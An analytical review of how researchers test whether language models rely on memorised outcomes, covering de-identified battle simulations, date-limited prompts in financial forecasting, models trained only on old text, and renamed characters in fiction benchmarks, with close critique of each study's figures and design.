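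The scores compare the simulations with history as it stood in early August 1914. The alliance score measures how closely the simulated groups of countries match the real ones. The score for war declarations and mobilisation is the Jaccard index, the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. The table gives average scores over seven runs, as percentages.

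| Model | Alliances: hidden / named | War declarations: hidden / named | Mobilisation: hidden / named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.8 / 97.4 | 54.6 / 14.2 | 92.1 / 100 |
| Claude 2 | 60.7 / 97.4 | 16.8 / 18.7 | 98.0 / 100 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.3 / 97.4 | 7.8 / 13.2 | 78.1 / 100 |

With the names restored, three models of very different ability reached the same alliance score. The United States always stayed neutral, and the Ottoman Empire always joined the side it had joined in history. With the names hidden, results varied between models and between runs of the same model, and the agents often signed non-intervention treaties that had no historical counterpart. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were recalling history when they saw the real names and genuinely simulating events when they did not.

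But they also told the agents in the named runs to replicate the historical record, and they scored those runs after the second round instead of the sixth. The instruction could account for much of the uniformity. The comparison shows that the models could reproduce the history on request. It doesn't show how much the names alone contributed, or that the models made no use of the history when the names were missing.

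Oddly, GPT-4's score for war declarations fell by forty points when the agents were named and it could copy history. The other two models improved slightly, from a very low base. Hua and colleagues explain that the named agents reproduced almost all the declarations of the whole war, whereas the answer key contained only the five pairs of countries at war at its outbreak. The Jaccard index penalises every extra pair, so recalling later declarations lowers the score. The key also omits Britain's declaration of war on Germany on 4 August, although the period the researchers chose included that day.

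This explanation is probably right, but it can't account for a score of 14% on its own. As an example of the excess, Hua and colleagues list six wars from the named runs. Four are in the key, so the list would score 4/7, or 57%, which is higher than GPT-4's score with the names hidden. Even if Britain, France, Russia and Serbia had each been at war with Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire, the twelve resulting pairs would include all five in the key and score 42%. Something else must have lowered the result. Some of the wars in the key may not have begun by the second round, or the scoring may have depended on which country declared war.

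Hua and colleagues also tried to change what a model remembered by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 108 questions and answers from an invented history in which Austria-Hungary did not declare war and the First World War never happened. They reasoned that if the model relied on memory, some of its simulations should now end peacefully, but all of them still led to a general war. The score for alliances fell from 43.4% to 31.0% and the score for mobilisation fell from 78.1% to 62.1%, which they attribute to damage to the model's reasoning. The score for war declarations rose from 7.8% to 15.2%.

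This is weak evidence against recall. About a hundred items may not displace what a model has learned from an enormous number of texts about 1914, and the paper reports no test of whether the model had learned the false history. Even if it had, what it learned about Austria-Hungary need not affect a simulation about "Country A". GPT-3.5 was also a poor choice of subject because its simulations had included wars between Britain and France and between Serbia and the United States, so it was not closely repeating history to begin with.

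GPT-4's errors with hidden names are more informative, because a model that was simply reciting the war would not make them. It had Britain declare war on Germany in only one run in seven, although this is among the best-known facts about 1914, and in another run Britain and France sided with Germany. It also responded to some changes in the facts. When the researchers replaced the assassination with an uneventful day, none of three runs led to war. When they replaced it with a clash between Austria-Hungary and Russia over the Dardanelles, two of three did. The model might have kept the peace without an assassination because textbooks call the assassination the trigger, but war over the Dardanelles is harder to explain that way. However, tripling France's army while cutting Germany's to a third made no clear difference to either country's willingness to fight, which is hard to reconcile with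 careful strategic reasoning.

### BattleAgent and WARBENCH

*BattleAgent*, which shares several authors with WarAgent, removes dates and the names of countries, leaders and places from its descriptions of the battles of Crécy, Agincourt, Poitiers and Falkirk. It doesn't report testing whether the model recognised the battles, or running the simulations with the names restored. Many identifying details remain. One army has longbows that pierce armour, dismounted men-at-arms and a strong position on high ground, and "Deploy Longbows" is among the actions an agent can choose. In the printed examples some agents still carry the label "France", though the authors may have restored it for readers.

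Memory can also affect the casualty estimates. *BattleAgent* uses GPT-4 as an observer that estimates losses from the armies' positions, weapons and actions. If that observer recognises a battle of the Hundred Years' War, it can favour the English whatever the commanders do. It doesn't seem to have copied the historical casualty figures. At Poitiers, English losses were near 2,000 in the simulations with GPT-4, while the historical account that *BattleAgent* uses gives about 40 men-at-arms killed. But a model may still remember that the longbowmen won without remembering how many of them died.

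*WARBENCH* takes more precautions. Its 136 scenarios come from conflicts since 1945, and human reviewers replace countries with labels such as "Nation A", places with geographical descriptions, and weapons with general categories. The researchers then screen for memorised material with a continuation test, comparing the model's output with the historical record. For open models, they also test statistically whether a text was in the training data, using the probabilities the model assigns to its words. They discard any scenario that fails, but do not report how many did.

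Both tests mainly detect remembered wording, and a newly written scenario contains little of it. The reviewers also missed some clues. The published sample, which resembles the 2008 battle for N'Djamena, the capital of Chad, still mentions T-55 tanks, Mi-24 helicopters and a dust storm carried by the Harmattan, a wind of West and Central Africa. It also describes a presidential palace under siege and rebels who have driven 600 kilometres across a desert. A specialist would have little trouble naming the city from these details.

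The refusals also make it likely that some models recognised the Arab-Israeli wars, or at least the region, from the remaining details. The commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google declined every scenario linked to that conflict, and none from the former Soviet states. *WARBENCH* attributes this to company policies on sensitive current politics. But the scenarios were supposed to be anonymous, and a policy on a particular conflict can take effect only if the text reveals which conflict it is.

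The task itself gives *WARBENCH* better protection. A model must write a plan, which other models grade against an expert checklist covering the choice of targets, the allocation of forces, timing and the protection of troops. Knowing who won the real battle doesn't help much with writing such a plan. A model could still recall a famous manoeuvre, but that would not give it the whole answer.

### What the missing details were worth

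*WARBENCH* could presumably have removed the Harmattan, but the storm limits the helicopters. A detail that identifies a battle often also helped to decide it. Every protocol of this kind has the same difficulty, including those that mask names in economic data.

CMDEF relabels both the Sherman and the PzIVf2 as "Medium Tank". Without the model names, an officer can't compare their guns and armour and will assume that the tanks are equal. Doumanas and colleagues answer that the relabelling treats both sides alike, but it isn't neutral, because it erases whatever advantage one side had. Their format has a place for equipment ratings, which could preserve the difference without the names if somebody fills them in accurately.

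Knowing which countries are fighting helps an analyst reason about a battle. A competent analyst who knew that the Allies were defending a beach in 1943 would ask about naval guns and air support even if the scenario didn't list them. Doumanas and colleagues want to keep this kind of background knowledge, but hiding the armies' nationalities removes it along with the knowledge of how Salerno ended. The problem is worse for Agincourt. Few readers would recognise the battle if the longbow were left out, but the scenario would then lack the main reason the smaller army won.

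WarAgent offers some direct evidence that hiding a country's identity can also remove facts that affect its decisions. When Hua and colleagues deleted the history of hostility between France and Germany from the countries' profiles, the two no longer went to war with each other. That history includes the Franco-Prussian War and the loss of Alsace-Lorraine, which are very strong clues to the identity of "Country F". A tester who deleted it to prevent recognition would also have changed the correct answer.

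*WARBENCH* measured the effect of missing information for a different purpose, to imitate the confusion of combat. With a random fifth of each scenario's sentences removed, the decision score of Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. It fell to 0.74 with two fifths removed and 0.52 with three fifths. Past that point, models tended to rely on whatever simple numbers remained, such as a comparison of troop counts. So a scenario can lose some of its text with little effect on the score, but these cuts were random, whereas de-identification targets the most distinctive details. A model given a heavily censored scenario might seem able only to compare troop counts because the tester had left it little else to reason about.

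The officers in CMDEF named the expected winner every time, which suggests that the scenarios kept enough information to settle at least that question. A tester could go further and remove clues one class at a time, starting with names, then dates, then equipment. After each step, models would try to identify the battle, and experts new to the scenario would try to solve it. The tester would stop at the point where models no longer recognize the battle but the experts can still find the answer, though some battles may have no such point.

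Another option is to avoid famous battles. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws about 1,200 questions from a database of more than 400,000 recorded games on a Chinese wargaming platform. The outcomes of these games are not well known, so testers can leave weapons, terrain and positions unchanged. In the part of the test on reading a battlefield, human players scored 79.9 and the best model 58.2. Using recorded games largely removes the problem of historical recall, but it also gives up the settled real-world results that made famous battles attractive.

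## Asking a model to forget how events turned out

A tester can also leave the names in and ask the model to reason as if it were an earlier date. The prompt might say that it is 12 September 1943 and that the model knows nothing later, then ask whether the beachhead at Salerno will hold. This keeps the nationalities, weapons and background knowledge that de-identification removes, but it relies on the model to set aside an outcome it knows, which people are bad at doing. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known.

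Much of the research comes from finance, where economists want to know whether a model could have forecast growth or share prices in, say, 2015. As with a battle, the model's training data may already include what happened, but finance has thousands of recorded outcomes to test.

### The non-identification argument

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, argue that a model's forecasts of events it has read about can't show how well it forecasts, whatever the prompt says. They compare the real model, whose training data runs up to a cutoff date, with an imaginary one trained by the same procedure but only on text from before the event. The researcher wants the imaginary model's answer but can observe only the real model's.

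An instruction to ignore later events changes the prompt but not the model's weights, so the outcome is still stored there. Suppose the model, under this instruction, answers that the Allies will hold. A model that had never learned the outcome might have given the same answer by weighing the forces, or it might have given the opposite answer, in which case the real model was only recalling the result. A wrong answer is just as hard to interpret, because the instruction may have worked and the model may have forecast badly, or the model may have used its knowledge of the period to imitate somebody who didn't know the outcome. The real model's answer therefore can't establish what a model without the outcome would have said, and economists call a quantity that the data can't determine "non-identified". The same argument applies to a model that developers have retrained to forget, because it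 may have learned only to withhold the information.

As with recognition probes, a model that fails a test for memory may still have the knowledge, so detected memorisation is only a lower bound on what the model has stored.

The proof is valid but shows less than it seems to. It assumes nothing about how the two models are related, and without such an assumption the behaviour of one can reveal hardly anything about the other. Researchers usually have more information than the proof assumes. If accuracy collapses exactly at the training cutoff, recall is by far the most likely explanation for the earlier accuracy, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues draw this inference themselves. The proof also doesn't settle whether the real model's answers change with the facts, which a tester can check by editing those facts.

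Hindsight would not change the answer to some tasks, and extracting a company's name from a report is usually one of them. But it can affect how a model judges the tone of a 2007 article about housing, because a model that knows about the 2008 crash may read the article as more ominous. In a military scenario, hindsight could similarly affect which weakness a model picks out as decisive, though not its count of the battalions.

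### What GPT-4o could recite

To show that the problem is real, Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for economic figures, giving it only the name of the series and the date. They also showed it a day's front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* and asked when they were published. The model's training data ended in October 2023.

| Test | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
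| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| S&P 500 share index, average error in daily close | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| S&P 500, direction of daily change correct | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| Headlines, year correct | 98.5% | 28.8% |
| Headlines, exact date correct | 47.0% | 7.9% |

The researchers illustrate the lower bound with Apple's share price. GPT-4o's average error was 36.4%, but fell to 5.9% when the prompt included the closing prices of the previous two months. This is a poor illustration, because anybody who knows last month's price can guess this month's fairly well. After the cutoff, when the model had nothing to recall, including the previous two months' prices still cut its error from 15.5% to 4.1%.

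They also gave GPT-4o an index's closing values for the previous two days and asked for the next one. It got the direction right on 69% to 81% of days before the cutoff, depending on the index. When the prompt asked it to "forecast" the value instead, it was right about 49% of the time. A tester who used only the second wording would have found no sign that the model remembered the values.

### Telling the model to stop at 2010

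Lopez-Lira and colleagues then told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They placed this limit in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), in the user's message, or in both. The table shows how often the model's figure fell on the correct side of 2.5%.

| Location of the limit | Correct, 1990–2010 | Correct, 2011–2023 | Refusals, 2011–2023 |
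|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 97.6% | 98.0% of 50 answers | 1 |
| User's message only | 98.8% | 66.7% of 18 answers | 32 |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% of 13 answers | 38 |

The paper emphasises the first row and contrasts its 98% with 40% for quarters after the real cutoff, but the 40% comes from six quarters at most. In the other rows, a limit in the user's message had a large effect, mostly by making the model decline to answer. This doesn't show that the model forgot anything, since it could refuse or give a worse figure while still being able to recall the right one.

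The instruction failed more clearly with the S&P 500. For each trading day, the user's message told GPT-4o to use no information from later than the day before. Its average error of 0.8% proves little on its own, because repeating the previous day's close would give a similar error without breaking the rule. The stronger evidence is that GPT-4o got the direction of the change right on 69.6% of days, compared with 42.2% after its real cutoff.

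### Masking companies

The researchers also tested masking, using a method by Joseph Engelberg and colleagues in which a language model replaces names, places, dates and numbers with labels. They masked the chief executive's opening remarks from companies' conference calls with investors and asked GPT-4o to identify the company, year and quarter. It named Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time, and each of the other four technology giants in at least 85% of calls. It named the company in 66% of calls for large companies, 41% for medium ones and 31% for small ones.

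The model would also need the date of a call to recall how the share price moved afterwards. It found the correct quarter and year for 93% of Apple's calls, but for less than 7% of the calls from each of the other six giants. Masking therefore usually hid the quarter, even though it failed to hide the companies. Companies were harder to identify from shorter texts, and GPT-4o identified 7.5% of the largest companies from single masked headlines. Lopez-Lira and colleagues compare this with 1.4% for random guessing, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%.

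Finally, they reduced each headline to one sentence of "economic logic", such as that a firm might gain revenue from a new market, and masked that sentence too. GPT-4o still identified Apple in 46% of cases but Nvidia in only 0.6%. It chose the correct industry from five groups about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and clearly beat chance only for consumer companies. Always answering "other" would have scored 52%. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the model could identify a company's industry at rates far above chance.

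### Forgetting facts, meanings and consequences

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tests prompts that set a date limit on a model's knowledge, using three datasets. The first has 675 questions about facts that changed, such as who is president of the United States. The second has 303 words whose meaning shifted. With a limit around 2010, "TikTok" should mean a ticking sound, not a video app. The third has 689 questions about events that were affected by something that happened after the limit. With a limit of 2018, a model asked when the Tokyo Olympics would take place should answer 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 had not yet happened.

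For facts and consequences, the model chose between two answers, one correct with hindsight and one correct at the earlier date. Forgetting counted as successful if the date limit made the model change its answer. For word meanings, software converted the model's definition into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured its similarity to the old and new definitions:

old-meaning share = similarity to old / (similarity to old + similarity to new).

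The test is lenient because any rise in this share after the instruction counted as success, even a slight shift towards the old meaning.

The average success rate across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and two versions of the prompt was 82.5% for facts, 70.0% for meanings and 19.2% for consequences. A question about the president directly indicates which knowledge to suppress. The Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to identify the pandemic as falling after the cutoff and then infer what else would have been different.

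Models trained to reason at length did much better at this. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of consequences, depending on the prompt, compared with 13% to 15% for DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 48% to 53%. But a model can reach "2020" by thinking about what somebody in 2018 would have said, without forgetting what happened. That works for the Olympics, which had a published schedule, but the winner at Salerno wasn't known in advance.

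### Leakage in *ExAnte*

*ExAnte*, which Liu and colleagues presented at the EACL computational linguistics conference in March 2026, measures temporal leakage, the use of information from after a stated date. For share prices and event dates, they first asked each model for the outcome with no date limit, and scored leakage only where the model answered correctly. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The last column gives the range of leakage rates when the prompt explicitly banned later information.

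| Task | Items | What counts as leakage | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a technology company's share price a year ahead | 1,757 | A prediction within 3% of the real price | 6–44% |
| Give the date of an unexpected later event | 304 | The correct date | 2–98% |
| List facts about a topic known before a date | 630 | A fact found only in the later version of its Wikipedia page | 10–21% |
| List notable research papers published before a date | 98 | A paper that appeared on or after the date | 77–86% |

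The ban cut GPT-4o's leakage on share prices from 87% of cases to 7%. For event dates, leakage was higher when the assumed date was closer to the event. With the ban, GPT-4o gave the correct date 38.0% of the time when the assumed date was a week before the event, 9.5% at a month and 3.5% at a year. This is discouraging for tests that use battles, because a tester would normally set the date just before the fighting. Asking a model to check its own answer and redo it if necessary often helped. Gemini's leakage at one week fell from 98% with the ban to 20% with self-checking.

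The event questions, however, are an odd test of forecasting. They ask for the exact date of a named disaster, so the question reveals that the disaster will happen, and the only acceptable response is to decline to answer. The printed example is also faulty, because it tells the model that today is 28 January 2012 and asks when the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* ran aground, which had happened fifteen days earlier.

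Low leakage can also come with strange answers. To catch evasive responses, Liu and colleagues compared the share-price predictions with those of human analysts. GPT-4o's average distance from the analysts rose from 72 without the ban to 491 with it, more than most of these shares cost. The model could have produced nonsense to avoid the correct price, or it could have successfully forgotten later events. Amazon and Alphabet each split their shares twenty for one in mid-2022, and most of the assumed dates were earlier. A model that answered as if it were late 2021 should therefore have predicted prices in the thousands of dollars, and the quality check would have penalised it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe this ambiguity between evasion and forgetting.

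The models in all these prompting experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that newer models may follow date limits better. Even if they do, a correct forecast could still have come from memory.

### Using events after the cutoff

The simplest way to rule out recall is to test a model on events that happened after its training data ended. Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend this as the main analysis, not as a small check added to results from earlier years. Their reason is statistical. With many old events and only *n* new ones, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly

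√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy on new events. Suppose a model's real accuracy is 60% and memory raises it to 70% on old events. With 30 new events, a standard one-sided test at the 5% level would detect this gap only about 30% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 150. Quarterly growth figures would take decades to supply that many, and wars with a clear winner are rarer still. Each new model also has a later cutoff, so the collection has to start again.

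The cutoff a developer reports can differ from the effective one, according to earlier research cited in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026). A tester can leave a margin of some months after the reported date, but this makes the sample even smaller, and famous older events such as a battle from 1943 remain excluded.

### Training only on old text

The other option is to train a model only on text that doesn't reveal the outcome. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several families of such models. Some have recent yearly cutoffs for financial research. Others stop before a historical date, including Ranke-4B, a "History LLMs" project by a team of economic historians.

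| Model | End of training text | Parameters (weights) | Size of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | Yearly, 1999 to 2024 | About 1.5 billion | 70 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | Several dates, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

These are small amounts of text. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) compare ChronoGPT-Instruct with a Qwen chat model of similar size trained on about 31 times as much text. An automatic judge preferred ChronoGPT's answers only 13% to 17% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The team's earlier paper, *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), stated that such models need not sacrifice performance, which may hold for the narrow task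 of predicting share returns from news but not for general conversation. Such models also take more work to build. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) points out that every new cutoff requires careful selection of texts and another round of training.

Bad scans are a further problem for historical models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, found that training on conventional machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They also trained a modern twin of talkie, their historical model, with the same design and computing budget but on text from the web. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that a reader in 1930 could not have understood roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language and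 number tasks.

Luo and colleagues also found that the language of a test affects scores. TypewriterLM scored 43% on an easy school science test, while a modern model, Qwen3-4B, scored 77%. When they rewrote questions from a separate test of everyday common sense in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen's fell from 66% to 54%. Some of the apparent weakness of historical models therefore comes from testing them in modern English.

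Later text can still get into the training data. An early version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues suggest that later text could come from misdated documents, or from modern introductions or footnotes in old books. Modern transcription software can also insert modern facts. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that a library had catalogued under the year of their first issue.

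Teaching such a model to hold a conversation can also introduce later knowledge or habits. For ChronoGPT, GPT-4.1 screened the sample conversations for anything from after 1999, but it could have missed some. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to converse with it, and they acknowledge that this gave it some modern habits. After this stage, an earlier version spoke in bulleted lists.

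Checks for leakage are weak when a model can recall little even from before its cutoff. TypewriterLM showed clear knowledge of at most 0.1% of events after its cutoff, but of only 6.2% of events before it, so it might well fail to mention a later event that was in its training data. In tests by He and colleagues, no version of ChronoGPT correctly named a future president or completed a sentence about a future event. But every version from 2015 to 2024 also failed to name Barack Obama as the winner of the 2008 election, which was well within the period its training data covered.

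Even so, these models allow some clean experiments. Talkie's training data contained no computer programs, so it couldn't recall code from a programming website, yet after a few examples in the prompt it could write some very simple programs. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

Historical models are harder to use for measuring how much another model relies on memory. He and colleagues had ChronoGPT and ordinary models choose shares from news headlines, always using a version of ChronoGPT from before the year in question. ChronoGPT's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 0.95, compared with 1.53 for the Qwen model and 1.76 for a larger Llama model. They conclude that at least 54% of the apparent forecasting ability remains without hindsight. The rest could come from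 memory or from the ordinary models' greater ability, and the comparison can't separate the two. Similarly, if a historical model analysed Salerno less well than a leading modern model, the reason might be that its training data didn't include the result, or that it was a much weaker model.

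## Renaming characters and rewriting plots in well-known fiction

Hiding the nationalities in a battle can also remove facts that help decide the outcome, but names in a story usually matter less. If somebody renamed every character in *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, the clues would still point to the same murderer, and a reader new to the book would lose almost nothing. A model that used the names to recall the plot should do worse on the renamed version.

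Jiang and Ferraro ran the most detailed test of this idea. They presented it at the EACL conference in March 2026, but the models they tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3) date from 2024.

### Whether the model still recognises the source

Jiang and Ferraro first checked how well renaming hides a source. They collected 200 passages, averaging 312 words, from 40 television series, films and novels, and asked each model to name the work. They then changed the characters' names in three ways. Sheldon and Amy from *The Big Bang Theory* could become P0 and P1 (placeholders), Andrew and Sally (names from the same culture), or Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang (names from another culture). The table shows how often each model named the source, in per cent.

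| Names in the passage | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 94 | 96 |
| Placeholders | 56 | 22 | 48 |
| Same culture | 56 | 52 | 58 |
| Another culture | 40 | 24 | 32 |

Even with Chinese names, the models identified between a quarter and two fifths of the passages. The team renamed only the main characters, which left plenty of other clues in the scripts. One printed scene mentions a pair of Chewbacca slippers and a possum in a closet, details a fan could use to identify the episode.

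Jiang and Ferraro conclude that names from another culture disrupt memory most in all three models. That is true of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but Llama identified the source slightly less often with placeholders. The difference is probably noise. All twelve scores are even numbers, which would be unlikely if each came from 200 passages. This suggests that each score comes from about 50 passages, in which case a single passage changes it by two points.

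Jiang and Ferraro suggest that cultural distance weakens the link between a name and a character. A more specific version of this seems plausible. A placeholder removes one clue and leaves the others, so the model can still identify the show from the slippers. "Andrew" fits an American sitcom as well as "Sheldon" does, so it doesn't count against the right answer, but "Jie Zhang" does because it suggests a Chinese drama. If this is right, the models' wrong guesses after the change to Chinese names should include many Chinese titles, but Jiang and Ferraro don't report the wrong guesses. The explanation also doesn't fit Llama, which did so badly with placeholders that misleading names could hardly make it worse.

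The difference matters because a misleading name can impair reasoning as well as recall. A model that reads a conversation about Thanksgiving between characters with Chinese names also has to reconcile the names with the setting, so a lower score could come from weaker recall or from the added difficulty.

### What renaming cost on six tasks

The main experiment used six existing tests of how well a model understands characters. In these tests, the model has to identify who is speaking in a television scene, link pronouns and names to the right person in film scripts, answer questions about scenes from *Friends*, summarise television episodes, find mentions of the criminal in episodes of *CSI*, and choose the personality trait shown in a passage from a classic novel. The table gives scores before and after renaming, with the drop in brackets. The examples in the paper's appendix use Chinese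 names.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 78.2 → 32.0 (46.2) | 61.4 → 31.9 (29.5) | 60.8 → 29.7 (31.1) |
| Pronouns and names | 58.3 → 49.6 (8.7) | 56.7 → 48.3 (8.4) | 47.4 → 34.6 (12.8) |
| *Friends* questions | 44.3 → 38.6 (5.7) | 45.7 → 42.9 (2.8) | 42.8 → 39.4 (3.4) |
| Summaries | 37.5 → 28.7 (8.8) | 40.1 → 25.9 (14.2) | 35.6 → 19.3 (16.3) |
| *CSI* criminal | 50.1 → 32.9 (17.2) | 48.3 → 34.7 (13.6) | 45.1 → 29.8 (15.3) |
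| Personality | 56.0 → 52.0 (4.0) | 62.0 → 46.0 (16.0) | 44.0 → 40.0 (4.0) |

Jiang and Ferraro give the largest drop as 45.2% in their abstract and 45.8% in their introduction. Neither figure matches their results, where GPT-4o drops 46.2 percentage points on the speaker task.

That figure is atypical, since half of the eighteen drops are below 13 points and those on the *Friends* questions are below 6. Jiang and Ferraro suggest that tasks about actions depend on memorised links between cues and names, while tasks about motives require inference. Llama's 16-point drop on personality doesn't fit this explanation well, although the personality scores are also all even numbers, so they may come from about 50 questions.

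Some of the other drops are hard to attribute to memory. The summary score measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference written by a person. If the reference still mentions Monica and the model writes about Bojing, the score falls even if the summary is good. Jiang and Ferraro don't report whether they renamed the references. Scores on *CSI* fell by 14 to 17 points, although the names they list as changed belong to the investigators. The criminal is usually a guest character, and these characters apparently kept their own names. A model could have lost track of which episode it was reading, or the mixture of Chinese detectives and American suspects could have confused it.

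Jiang and Ferraro also claim that models did better on some benchmarks when they had less access to memory. Recall can certainly mislead a model, but renaming lowered all eighteen scores, so these results don't show it.

### How renaming changes the speaker task

The speaker task had the largest drops, and renaming also alters it the most. Each line of the script carries a label such as P0 or P1, and the model must match the labels to characters. With the original names, a model that knows *Friends* can attribute a self-mocking joke to Chandler. After renaming, the right answer is presumably "Jingjing", and the model's knowledge of *Friends* helps only if it works out that Jingjing is Chandler. If the scene doesn't show what Jingjing is like, even a model that reasons perfectly has to guess.

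To make up for this, the researchers added short character descriptions written by GPT-4, which described Monica, for example, as responsible, caring and organised. The model must now match lines to a personality profile in the prompt, whereas the original task required knowledge of the characters. The new version may be a better test of reasoning, but the difference between the two scores no longer measures memory alone.

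Jiang and Ferraro report that adding the descriptions made little difference. Their chart appears to show this for the original script, where a description of Monica adds little for a model that can already recall who she is. Comparing the renamed script with and without the descriptions would be more useful.

According to the main text, the Chinese names kept each character's gender, but the list given for *Friends* is labeled as gender-swapped in the appendix. Monica becomes Bojing and Joey becomes Cuixia, and GPT-4 described Bojing as a man and Cuixia as a woman. If the main experiment used this list, some of the drop could come from names that clash with the pronouns and relationships in the scene.

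Jiang and Ferraro had three graduate students each answer 100 multiple-choice questions, first with the original names and then with the new ones, to check that renaming had left the questions answerable. The two who had never seen the series scored 46.2% and 60.7% on the originals, and 47.1% and 58.0% after renaming. The one who knew it went from 86.6% to 84.4%. Jiang and Ferraro report the largest change as 2.2 points in the main text and 7.2 in the appendix, but it is 2.7 according to these scores. The scores are also puzzling because 100 questions should give whole-number percentages.

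The small losses are also less reassuring than they look, because each student saw the same questions twice, with the originals first, and could remember their earlier answers. Giving the two versions to separate groups would have avoided this.

The student who knew the series scored at least 26 points higher on the originals than the other two, so knowing the characters helps people a great deal too. Renaming took this legitimate background knowledge away from the models along with any memorised lines, and the 46-point drop combines the two losses. But the other two students scored 47% and 58% with the new names, while the models scored about 30% on the speaker task, where guessing among four options would give 25%. If the questions were comparable, the renamed scenes contained evidence that people could use but these models mostly couldn't.

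### Asking for recall or for inference

In another test, Jiang and Ferraro left the scripts unchanged and varied the instructions. One prompt told the model to retrieve the speakers' names directly from memory, without considering traits or context. The other told it to use relationships, events and personality, and not to retrieve who said the lines. The table shows accuracy on the speaker task as a range across two wordings of each instruction.

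| Model | No special instruction | Told to recall | Told to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 77.3–77.7% | 69.8–70.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.2% | 57.1–57.6% | 51.6–52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.4% | 58.3–58.9% | 49.3–49.9% |

The recall prompt made little difference, and Jiang and Ferraro conclude that the models were already relying on memory. But a model that ignored the prompt would produce the same result. The scores also vary for other reasons. DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.8% without special instructions in the main experiment and 56.4% in this one, a larger difference than the recall prompt made for any model.

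The fall of about seven to nine points with the inference prompt shows that the instruction affected the answers but, as with date limits, not that the models stopped recalling. Both wordings told the models to give only the final choice. None of these models reasons at length before answering unless asked to, so they had no space for the inference the prompt requested. They also still had to match their inferences to "known characters", which requires knowledge of the show.

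Adding the inference prompt to renaming gave no clear benefit. Compared with renaming alone, it lowered fifteen of the eighteen scores, left one unchanged and raised two by no more than two points. Jiang and Ferraro nevertheless write that performance partially recovers with this prompt.

### Mysteries with new names

A detective story has a single answer, which a model can easily have learned. *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) tested models on mysteries from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, and assumed that the models had probably read both the stories and discussions of them. The collection includes many Sherlock Holmes stories, several Agatha Christie novels and *Crime and Punishment*. The paper used each story with its original names and in four renamed versions, one with ordinary names and one each with names from the Harry Potter books, Hollywood and Bollywood.

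GPT-4 Turbo named the culprit 83.5% of the time, GPT-4o 82.7% and the smaller GPT-4o mini 74.1%. Gupta took the most common of ten answers in each case. The differences between versions and prompts appear only in charts and in words:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Original names | Highest accuracy |
| Ordinary replacement names | Noticeably lower |
| Harry Potter, Hollywood or Bollywood names | Higher than with ordinary replacements, and similar to one another |
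| Plain question | Lowest accuracy of the four prompts |
| Told to check its answer | Higher |
| Told to reason step by step | Higher still |
| Both instructions | About the same as step by step |

According to Gupta's abstract, however, famous names do the most harm. Leelawat and Griffin (2026) report in *Watson & Holmes* that changing the names lowered performance by only about 1% to 3%. They take this drop as a sign that GPT-4o's training data included the stories, and doubt that renaming removes the effect of that exposure.

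Renaming removed very little from *The Hound of the Baskervilles*. The data Gupta released on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, includes two altered versions of the novel. Both still open with the title in capitals and "by A. Conan Doyle", and one is subtitled as another adventure of "Vandeleur Hindhead". In a line of *A Study in Scarlet*, software changed the first name but not the surname, leaving "MR. Joseph HOLMES". In a copy of the data elsewhere on Hugging Face, "The Adventure of the Blue Carbuncle" still begins with the narrator calling on a friend on the second morning after Christmas.

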